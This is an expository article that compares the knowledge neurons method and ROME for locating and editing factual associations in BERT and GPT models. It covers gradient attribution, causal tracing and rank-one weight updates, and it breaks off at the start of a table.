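# Knowledge neurons and ROME: two ways to locate and edit facts in language models

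## Background: facts in a transformer and the two papers

Knowledge neurons and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) are two methods for finding where a language model stores a fact and changing that fact without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words given other words, and it learns many facts from its training text. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a handful of individual units in the network express each fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a different kind of model and different methods for locating and editing facts. Both methods edit the same component of the network, and both papers build on the same earlier account of how that component works.

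### What it means for a model to know a fact

A model given the words "The capital of Ireland is" may continue with "Dublin". In this literature, knowing a fact mostly means being able to do this. Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Ireland, capital, Dublin), turn the subject and relation into a prompt, and check whether the model supplies the object. Dai and colleagues call the subject and object the head and tail entities. They follow a 2019 paper by Fabio Petroni and colleagues in saying that a model knows a fact if it can predict the correct answer. For simplicity, they use only single-word answers.

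This is a weak standard, since a model could have memorized one sentence and still fail when the question is reworded. Meng and colleagues therefore distinguish knowing a fact from saying it. Someone who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can use the fact in sentences very different from the one they learned it from, and Meng and colleagues expect the same of a model.

### Inside a transformer

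Both groups study transformers, the architecture used in most modern language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, and the updated vector is called a hidden state. The computation therefore forms a grid with one hidden state for each token at each layer. The model then converts a hidden state from the last layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

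A layer changes a hidden state by adding two things to it. Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron; Dai and colleagues call it a feed-forward network, or FFN) then works on each position separately. Meng and colleagues express the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ as a sum, which in slightly different notation is

$$h_{l,i} = h_{l-1,i} + \mathrm{Attention}_{l,i} + \mathrm{MLP}_{l,i}$$

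The first term on the right is the token's state after the previous layer, and the other two are the contributions of attention and the MLP layer. Because each layer adds to the state and does not overwrite it, later layers can still read much of what earlier layers wrote.

The MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them. The first matrix expands the incoming vector into a longer list of numbers. The nonlinearity pushes most of the negative numbers to zero or close to it, and the second matrix maps the list back to the original length. Each position in the longer list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation. In BERT-base, the model that Dai and colleagues examined, a vector of 768 numbers expands to 3,072 and shrinks back to 768. The model has 12 layers, so a search for the fact about Ireland's capital covers 36,864 neurons.

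### The MLP layer as a memory

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, yet most early research on the architecture went into attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, turned to the neglected part and proposed that it works like a lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, one can write the output of an MLP layer for an input vector $x$ as a sum over its neurons:

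$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the vector of weights leading into neuron $i$, $v_i$ is the vector of weights leading out of it, and $f$ is the nonlinearity. When $x$ aligns with $k_i$, the product $x \cdot k_i$ is large, so the neuron activates strongly and the layer adds a large multiple of $v_i$ to its output. So $k_i$ acts as a key and $v_i$ as its value, which Dai and colleagues call the neuron's value slot. Unlike an ordinary lookup table, the layer returns a blend of many values, each weighted by how well its key matches $x$. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention. This interpretation is still in use, and the same sum appears in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

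The formula holds whatever the neurons do, but the claim that individual keys and values mean something has to be tested. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer, and sampled 160 keys. For each key, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", another to text about television shows, and another to statements that something is part of something else. The researchers also converted each value $v_i$ into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top word with the word that came next in the passage that best matched the key. The two words almost never agreed through layer 10. From layer 11, the agreement rate climbed to 3.5%, which is small but far above the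 0.0004% expected by chance.

These results support the idea that the layers store patterns. They don't establish that the layers store facts, and some of the same measurements cast doubt on the idea that single neurons do. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. When at least one neuron did match the layer, the word to predict was a common one with little factual content, such as "the" or "of", in 60% of cases.

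Dai and colleagues hypothesized that a transformer's feed-forward layers store facts, and they treated each neuron in those layers as a separate memory. They proposed that each fact has its own small set of neurons, called knowledge neurons, and that the fact should be edited by changing those neurons' value slots.

Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole second matrix as a linear associative memory, an idea from neural network research of the early 1970s. Here a key is the full list of activations that an input produces across the layer's neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues use the word for a fixed set of weights belonging to one neuron. The value is the full vector that the matrix outputs. A matrix $W$ stores a collection of keys $k_j$ and their values $v_j$ if $W k_j \approx v_j$ for every pair.

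Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the Eiffel Tower activates them at strengths 2 and 1, while the Louvre activates them at strengths 1 and 2. Both neurons are active for both subjects, so neither is specific to one subject. The matrix can still hold a separate output for each subject because the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) point in different directions. Altering one value slot to change the Eiffel Tower's output also shifts the Louvre's. But adding $2d$ to the first slot and subtracting $d$ from the second, for some vector $d$, changes the Eiffel Tower's output by $3d$ and leaves the Louvre's unchanged. If facts overlap in this way, editing neuron by neuron will tend to disturb other facts, but the simpler picture is good enough if each fact has neurons more or less to itself.

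Researchers disagree about whether "knowledge" is the right word for what these methods find. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute to both papers the thesis that models recall facts through MLP weights much as one reads from a key-value memory, and call it "at best, an oversimplification". They applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar and found that it works there too. In BERT, "this" and "that" share one prominent neuron, and "these" and "those" share another. They argue that MLP weights store patterns of token expression, some of which happen to look like facts. Finding neurons for grammatical number doesn't rule out neurons for facts such as Ireland's capital, but it weakens the inference that neurons found this way store knowledge.

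### BERT and GPT

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built a model that uses the words on both sides of every position in all its layers. It answers factual questions by filling in a blank. Given "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a special mask token, it predicts the masked word. The blank can be anywhere in the sentence. In one template that Dai and colleagues use, "[Y] and its product [X]", Y is the missing answer, so the model has to name the maker from a product mentioned only after the blank.

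GPT models are autoregressive, so they predict the next token from the tokens before it, and attention at each position reaches only that position and earlier ones. They cannot use a template that puts the answer first. More importantly for locating facts, the hidden state at a subject's name cannot depend on later words. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle", the states at "Needle" contain no information from "is in downtown". Whatever an MLP layer retrieves there must be information about the Space Needle in general, and later positions extract the city from it. In "The capital of Ireland is", however, the relation comes before the subject, so the state at "Ireland" can already reflect that the question is about a capital.

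BERT offers no such separation, because the states at "Ireland" and at the mask can both take in the whole sentence, wherever the relation appears. Dai and colleagues look for their neurons at the mask, where the model produces the answer. Meng and colleagues compare all positions and find that the last token of the subject's name matters most for their method. The two groups therefore use different tools and also look at different points in the recall of a fact.

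The account of MLP layers as memories had also moved from one kind of model to another, from models that predict the next token to masked models like BERT. Geva and colleagues ran the original experiments on a next-token model, although Meng and colleagues describe it as a masked one. Geva and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to BERT but left the check to future work.

### The two papers

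Damai Dai, of Peking University, worked on knowledge neurons during an internship at Microsoft Research, with five co-authors from the two institutions. They posted the paper in April 2021 and published it in May 2022 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. All their experiments use BERT-base. The paper is mainly about finding knowledge neurons. Editing appears in two case studies, which they call preliminary and offer as a proof of concept.

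Kevin Meng of MIT and David Bau of Northeastern University, who contributed equally, wrote the ROME paper with Alex Andonian of MIT and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion. They posted it in February 2022 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They mainly study GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They repeat the central experiments on GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

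According to Meng and colleagues, the earlier paper's method edits facts in BERT by using gradients to find important neurons and then writing the embedding of the new object into the matching rows of an MLP matrix. On their project page, they summarize the paper as proposing that individual neurons encode individual facts. This is a little too strong, since Dai and colleagues assign a fact to a small group of neurons and find that facts with the same relation often share some of them.

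The ROME paper also uses the older knowledge neurons method as a baseline, called KN. Meng and colleagues ran EleutherAI's reimplementation on GPT-2 XL with its default settings. Dai and colleagues had written that their method would carry over easily to other pretrained models, but had reported results only for BERT. A poor score for KN on GPT-2 XL could therefore be due to a flaw in the per-neuron idea, the change of architecture, or settings that had not been tuned for this model.

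### What a good edit has to do

Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Meng and colleagues choose false facts like this one because the model initially gives them a low probability, so an edit must change its predictions substantially to succeed. They judge the result by three criteria.

Efficacy means that the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. For example, it completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome".

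Generalization means that the model also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded, for instance as "The Eiffel Tower can be found in". Meng and colleagues sometimes use the word more broadly, to include related questions. For example, the edited model should also direct a visitor to Rome when asked how to travel to the tower.

Specificity means that facts about other, similar subjects stay as they were. The Louvre should still be in Paris.

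Niu and colleagues call the same criteria reliability, generality and locality. None is very useful alone, because a model that answers "Rome" to every question about a landmark has perfect efficacy and generalization, and an unedited model has perfect specificity.

The table compares the two studies. Integrated gradients score a neuron by adding up the gradient of the answer's probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. Causal tracing corrupts the subject's embeddings, restores one internal state, and measures how much the correct answer's probability recovers.

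| | Dai and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base, 12 layers | Mainly GPT-2 XL, 48 layers; also GPT-J, 28 layers |
| Unit examined | Single neurons in MLP layers | Hidden states and the outputs of MLP and attention layers; for editing, one whole MLP matrix |
| Token position | The masked token | All tokens; for editing, the last subject token |
| Locating method | Integrated gradients, plus a filter for neurons that recur across wordings | Causal tracing |
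| Editing method | KN edit: changes to the value slots of a few knowledge neurons | ROME: one new fact written into one MLP matrix |

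## Locating a fact: gradient attribution and causal tracing

### Scoring each neuron

For a prompt about Ireland's capital, Dai and colleagues measure how much each neuron at the masked position contributes to the probability of "Dublin". Let $\overline{w}$ be a neuron's activation when the model runs normally, and let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the researchers fix that activation at $w$. The neuron's attribution score is

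$$\mathrm{Attr} = \overline{w}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha \overline{w})\, d\alpha$$

where $P'$ is the gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability changes with the activation. The integral covers the whole rise from zero because the gradient at the normal value alone could mislead. It is close to zero for a neuron that has already pushed the probability near its ceiling. In practice, they replace the integral with a sum over 20 evenly spaced steps:

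$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{\overline{w}}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\overline{w}\right)$$

This is an application of integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. One of its properties is completeness: the scores of all the inputs that vary add up to the total change in the output. If only one neuron varies, its score must equal the whole change. The chain rule gives the same result, since the derivative of $P(\alpha\overline{w})$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $\overline{w}\,P'(\alpha\overline{w})$, and so

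$$\mathrm{Attr} = P(\overline{w}) - P(0)$$

The score is therefore how much the answer's probability falls when the neuron's activation drops to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 40% normally and 34% with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.06, regardless of the probabilities at activations in between.

A neuron's score equals the effect of removing it only if neurons are scaled one at a time, and the running time makes it unlikely that they were. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds to process a fact with nine prompts. Scaling 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 steps for each prompt, would take about 6.6 million gradient computations, or half a million per second. Scaling all the neurons of a layer together would take only 2,160. In that case, the scores within a layer would add up to the probability lost by zeroing the whole layer at the masked position, but individual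 scores could be misleading. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer. Removing one would not change the answer's probability, so its score should be zero, but joint scaling divides the credit between them.

### From scores to knowledge neurons

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score. They expect some of these to reflect syntax or particular words rather than the fact, so they compare different wordings of the same fact. A neuron stays if it passes the threshold in more than 70% of a fact's prompts. For each relation, they adjust the 70% cutoff in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. Their data cover 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 prompt templates per relation.

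The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in BERT's top layers. The tuning guarantees a small number, so the count is not much of a discovery. It is more informative to test whether these neurons behave differently from others, so the researchers used a baseline that scores neurons by activation alone and then applies the same filter.

| | Attribution score | Activation baseline |
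|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when the neurons are at zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when their activations double | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes in probability are relative, so a fall of 29.03% would lower an answer's probability from 40% to about 28%. Suppressing the neurons that supposedly express a fact often leaves the answer with most of its original probability.

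The baseline comparison shows that the selected neurons matter much more than merely active ones. But zeroing is a weak check on the selection, since the attribution score already approximates the effect of zeroing a neuron. Doubling the activations is a better check because it takes them outside the range over which the score sums gradients.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from the Bing search engine. A fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that contained both the fact's subject and its object, with the object masked. The average was 0.019 on passages chosen only for containing the subject, with a random word masked. The two sets of passages differ in both their content and the kind of word masked, so a neuron that responds to city names in general would also activate more strongly when the masked word is "Dublin".

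Their individual examples are partial evidence against this objection. The two neurons for Ireland's capital averaged an activation of 5.77 on a sentence describing Dublin as the capital and largest city of Ireland, but 1.27 on one describing it as perhaps the country's most iconic destination. "Dublin" was the masked word in both, so the neurons also respond to something about the relation.

EleutherAI's reimplementation, *knowledge neurons*, produced results broadly similar to the original's for zeroing and doubling, using a version of BERT that ignores capitalization. Zeroing affected supposedly unrelated facts slightly more than in the original, possibly because some of them were the same fact under another label. For GPT models, the software scores the last position in the prompt by default, so it also doesn't score the subject's name unless the prompt ends with it.

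### Damaging a prompt and restoring one state

Causal tracing, the method that Meng and colleagues use, consists of three runs. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, GPT-2 XL processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the researchers restore the clean run's hidden state at one token and layer, then let the rest of the computation proceed without further changes. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information that helps produce the answer.

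Write $P$ for the correct answer's probability in the clean run, $P_*$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ for its probability after restoring state $h$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

The total effect measures the damage, and the indirect effect measures how much of it one state repairs.

The experiment used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL already answered correctly, with ten noise samples for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted one, which the paper reports as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half the total. (An appendix puts the restored probability at 15.0%, which would make the effect only about 6.5 points.) This early site,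 at the subject's name, was the new finding. A second group of important states appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which was unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from the final state there.

To find which component supplied the information in an important hidden state, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the last subject token, the indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers, in the group centered on layer 17, and at only 1.6 points for attention. This is evidence that MLP layers across a broad middle range of the network supply the information, but it doesn't show that layer 17 alone holds the fact.

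The researchers also tested whether a restored state needs the later MLP layers to have its effect. They again restored one clean state at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one in higher layers helped almost as much as before. They found no such transition when they held attention to its corrupted values instead.

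Meng and colleagues propose that middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. The results fit this account. A clean state in a low layer identifies the Space Needle, but the MLP layers above it still have to add what the model has learned about the tower. By the higher layers, the state already includes that information, so the remaining MLP layers matter little.

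They found a similar pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in early layers mattered more in both. The early site also appeared when they corrupted the token after the subject, so it doesn't depend on the last subject token being the last corrupted one. With noise of only one standard deviation, though, the answer kept most of its probability, so there was too little damage to measure a repair.

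The last subject token is not decisive for every fact. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". In both cases, the first word already provides most of the information needed to predict the answer. In another example, no group of MLP layers at the subject's name had a strong effect, and the model seemed to base its prediction that the person played the piano on the word "performing" in the prompt.

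### Top layers or middle layers?

Dai and colleagues place facts in the top layers of BERT, while Meng and colleagues place them in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the token positions they examined. Dai and colleagues looked only at the mask, so they could not have found a site at the word "Ireland". Meng and colleagues also found that late layers matter at the position where the model produces its answer. Restoring ten layers of attention centered on layer 32 at that position recovered about 8 points of probability. Dai's method could not have detected this contribution either, because it scores only MLP neurons.

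The two interventions also measure different things, because the knowledge-neuron method removes a part from an intact run, while causal tracing restores a part in a damaged one. If a model holds two copies of a fact and either is enough for the right answer, removing one copy has no effect, but restoring one in a damaged run repairs the answer. If the answer requires two parts working together, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it. A network could therefore produce both papers' results if it retrieved a fact redundantly in its middle layers and then passed it through a few indispensable neurons near the output.

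Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing with integrated gradients and found that the gradient maps were scattered and showed neither the importance of the last subject token nor the role of the middle MLP layers. However, they applied integrated gradients to whole hidden states and to the full outputs of MLP and attention layers. They did not score individual neurons or filter them across different wordings of the same fact, as the knowledge neurons method does. The comparison is a reason to prefer causal tracing to this use of integrated gradients, but it doesn't test the knowledge neurons method.

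In *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Chun and Hur (2024) compared the methods more closely by computing Dai's neuron score in GPT-2 XL at all token positions and averaging the results over 500 prompts. The scores pointed to early layers, and the researchers selected layer 1 for editing, whereas causal tracing pointed to layer 17. The methods disagree even when the model and token positions are the same, so position can't be the whole explanation. The gradient method also pointed to the bottom of the network in GPT-2 XL, but to the top in BERT.

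Chun and Hur's ROME edits scored 99.88 for reliability at layer 17 and 65.58 at layer 1. In their experiment, this supports using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, but Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer with the strongest trace is generally a poor predictor of the best layer to edit.

### Grammar as a control

Neither method has a built-in way to recognize a fact. Dai and colleagues filter across wordings to remove neurons for syntax and vocabulary, assuming that those features change from prompt to prompt while the fact stays the same. But the filter also keeps neurons for anything else that stays the same. For instance, all the prompts about Ireland's capital have the answer "Dublin", so a neuron that only made this word more likely could survive the filter. A useful control would be a set of prompts that express a different fact in the same way, which Dai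 and colleagues list among their planned additions.

Niu and colleagues tested the same weakness with grammar. They took 1,000 sentences containing "this", "that", "these" or "those" and inserted one determiner-noun pair at a time into all of them, so that the context varied but the grammatical number did not. The search returned the plural neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Both neurons were in BERT's upper layers, where the search also finds neurons for facts.

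Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of other plural words that were not used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but can precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together, not a rule of grammar. The same concern applies to facts, since "Ireland", "capital" and "Dublin" also often occur together.

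Zeroing the neurons shifted the model's probabilities, but too little to change most of its choices. In the grammar test where zeroing did the most damage, BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. The neurons contribute to agreement between determiner and noun, but the model rarely needs them to get it right.

There is also reason to doubt that so few neurons are relevant. In *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga changed the activations of individual neurons and measured the effect on the output's probability. The probability changed roughly linearly with the activation, with some neurons raising it and others lowering it, and a broad range of neurons could influence a factual answer. Dai's threshold and filter would discard most of these neurons even if their combined effect were large.

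When Niu and colleagues applied causal tracing to sentences that test grammatical agreement, they could not distinguish the early site from the late one. They report that many traces of facts lack the distinction too, so the grammar result does not establish that the two-site pattern is specific to recalling facts. In Meng and colleagues' averages over 1,000 facts, the 95% confidence intervals separate the peaks from their surroundings, but the average pattern may not hold for every fact.

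### The same fact in different words

If a model stores a fact in one place, tracing should find it in about the same place however the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used a graphical tool for exploring such methods to trace a few facts in GPT-2 XL under different wordings. They traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, the traced layer moved between layers 18 and 14.

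These examples are hand-picked, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs deeper study. They also found that the results tended to fall in the same general region of the network. This is compatible with the idea that middle layers retrieve facts, but it casts doubt on locating a fact in any single layer.

The Eiffel Tower example also shows a limit on what a trace can locate, because a trace measures the whole path from the subject to the answer, including the part that depends on the question. The first and third prompts begin with the same three words, so GPT-2 XL's clean states at "Eiffel Tower", and anything its MLP layers retrieve there, are the same in both. The move from layer 16 to layer 20 must have another cause, such as the way later positions use those states or the random noise in the corrupted run.

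*Knowledge Localization* (2024) raises a similar problem for knowledge neurons. It rejects the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of neurons and proposes "query localization", in which the neurons depend on the query. On this view, Dai's filter keeps only the neurons that several queries share and discards neurons that the model may need for one wording but not another.

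## Changing a fact: the two editing rules and the choice of layer

### Rewriting the value slots of knowledge neurons

Suppose BERT completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", and someone wants it to answer "Cork". Dai and colleagues start from the fact's knowledge neurons and drop any that 10% or more of the relation's facts share. A neuron that also helps to produce "Paris" for France would carry the edit over to France. They then replace the value slot $v_i$ of each remaining neuron with

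$$\hat v_i = v_i - t + 8t'$$

where $t$ is the word embedding of the old answer and $t'$ that of the new one. The edit alters about four value slots of 768 numbers each, and it needs no training.

The rule makes sense because BERT scores a candidate word by comparing its processed state at the mask with the word's embedding. Adding the embedding of "Cork" to that state should therefore make "Cork" more likely. This is most plausible near the top of the network, where fewer layers remain to transform what a neuron adds. Dai's method finds most of its neurons there.

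To erase a whole relation, such as place of birth, Dai and colleagues reverse the selection. They take the 20 neurons that appear most often among the relation's facts and set their value slots to zero.

### How ROME writes a fact

ROME changes the second matrix $W$ of a single MLP layer. To change the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome, it needs a key that represents the tower and a value that makes the model answer "Rome". It then alters $W$ so that the key retrieves the value.

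The key is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name. These activations vary with the words before the name, so Meng and colleagues average them over several short texts:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $x_j$ is a random prefix generated by the model, and $k(\cdot)$ gives the activations. The paper's main text specifies 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but an appendix specifies 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Leaving out the prefixes lowered the overall editing score from 89.2 to 86.1, while adding more or longer ones made almost no difference.

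To find the value, ROME searches for a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if the layer output it at the last subject token. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

where $P_z$ gives the model's predictions with $z$ in place and $P$ gives its normal predictions. The first term is small when the new object $o^*$ is a likely completion of the prompt $p$. The second compares predictions for a prompt $p'$ of the form "Eiffel Tower is a", and it grows if the edit changes what kind of thing the subject is. The search takes at most 20 gradient steps and adjusts only $z$, leaving the model's weights alone.

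The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The last step inserts the pair $(k_*, v_*)$, where $v_*$ is the vector that the search found. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the layer and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

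$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

They want a new matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while satisfying $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly. Adding this constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives

$$\hat W KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$. With $C = KK^T$, the result is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

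where the formula for $\Lambda$ follows from the constraint. The update is the product of one column vector and one row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives ROME its name. Because $V$ has dropped out, nobody needs to know which facts the layer already holds.

Training probably didn't produce an exact least-squares memory, but the formula doesn't require one. It follows from a more general result that Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Moir* for editors of this kind. Among all updates that produce the new value, the formula's update causes the smallest total squared change in the layer's outputs for the old keys.

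### What the matrix C protects

The old keys are also unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 key vectors collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They include every token, not just subject names. An average over the sample works as well as a sum, because multiplying $C$ by a constant leaves the update unchanged.

A layer with two neurons shows what $C$ does. Let

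$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

This $C$ describes a memory in which the key (1, 0) has occurred four times and the key (0, 1) once. The layer currently outputs (1, 1) for $k_*$, so the output has to change by (2, 0). Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the denominator is 1.25, and therefore

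$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps (1, 1) to (3, 1), as required. The output for the common key (1, 0) shifts by 0.4, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) shifts by 1.6. If $C$ were the identity matrix, both would shift by 1. If we count the common key four times, the total squared change is 3.2 with the actual $C$ and 5 with the identity matrix.

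In the earlier example, an edit changed the output for the Eiffel Tower and left the output for the Louvre unchanged. This is an extreme case of the same rule, because ROME would make that edit if $C$ consisted almost entirely of the Louvre's key.

But $C$ can protect only what is in the sample. Kwon and colleagues tested this with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that also relies on $C$ but inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. They made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, whose training data are public. The edits lowered the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 77.3% to 35.2% when $C$ was estimated from Wikipedia, and to 48.5% when it was estimated from the model's own mix of pretraining data. Keys that matter for mathematics are rare in Wikipedia, so they get as little protection as (0, 1) in the example. One ROME edit should do far less damage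 than thousands of MEMIT edits, but the bias in $C$ is the same.

### The KN edit is also a rank-one update

Within one layer, the KN edit has the same algebraic form as ROME, although neither paper presents it that way. Let the value slots be the columns of $W$. Let $u$ be a list with a 1 for each chosen neuron and a 0 for every other neuron, and let $d = 8t' - t$. Adding $d$ to each chosen column gives

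$$\hat W = W + d\,u^T$$

So $u$ corresponds to ROME's $C^{-1}k_*$, and $d$ corresponds to $\Lambda$. If the neurons are in different layers, each layer gets its own rank-one update. For example, the two neurons for Ireland's capital are in layers 9 and 10.

For any key $q$, the knowledge-neuron edit changes the layer's output by $(u \cdot q)\,d$, where $u \cdot q$ is the sum of the chosen neurons' activations. The edit isn't scaled to reach a target output. If the activations add up to 0.5 for one fact and 5 for another, the second edit is ten times as strong, so the fixed multiplier of 8 may be too weak for the first and too strong for the second. ROME first checks that the rest of the model turns $v_*$ into the right answer, then scales $\Lambda$ so that the layer outputs exactly $v_*$ for the averaged key.

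Dropping widely shared neurons helps protect other facts from the KN edit, as $C$ does in ROME, but more crudely. The KN edit adds the same vector to every chosen slot, so it can't add to one slot and subtract from another to cancel its effect on a different subject.

A failed KN edit is therefore weak evidence against knowledge neurons, because Dai's method could have found the right neurons and then written the wrong vector into them. Optimizing $d$ for each fact, as ROME does with its value, would help show whether the choice of neurons or the choice of vector caused the failure.

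### Choosing a layer by tracing

ROME also requires choosing a layer. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues use layer 18 for every fact. They describe it as the center of the MLP layers' causal effect. Their traces peak at layer 17, but they number the layers in those results from zero, so this is probably the same layer.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested the choice of layer and token by running ROME at every combination of the two. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalization highest at the 18th layer. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, disturbed other subjects, or both. On average, the best place to edit matched the place causal tracing had identified.

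Meng and colleagues take successful edits as evidence that they understand where and how the model stores facts. But they also conjecture that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can hold the fact, but not that the model stored it there before the edit.

The averages can also agree even if a fact's own trace is useless for deciding where to edit it. This would happen if layer 18 were the best layer to edit for every fact, while the traces of individual facts peaked at random layers averaging 18.

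### Testing the match fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing results match editing success on individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and ran causal tracing on each, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers at a time. They also used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. Their rewrite score measures how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

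At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the variance must therefore come from the difference between layer 28 and the other layers, which leaves little variance for tracing to explain.

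Other results from the same study largely answer this objection. Hase and colleagues found no useful relationship when they measured success by reworded prompts or the effect on neighboring subjects, or when they used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset. They also tried other editing methods and changed the task to bring it closer to what causal tracing measures. The table shows the tasks for a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

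| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
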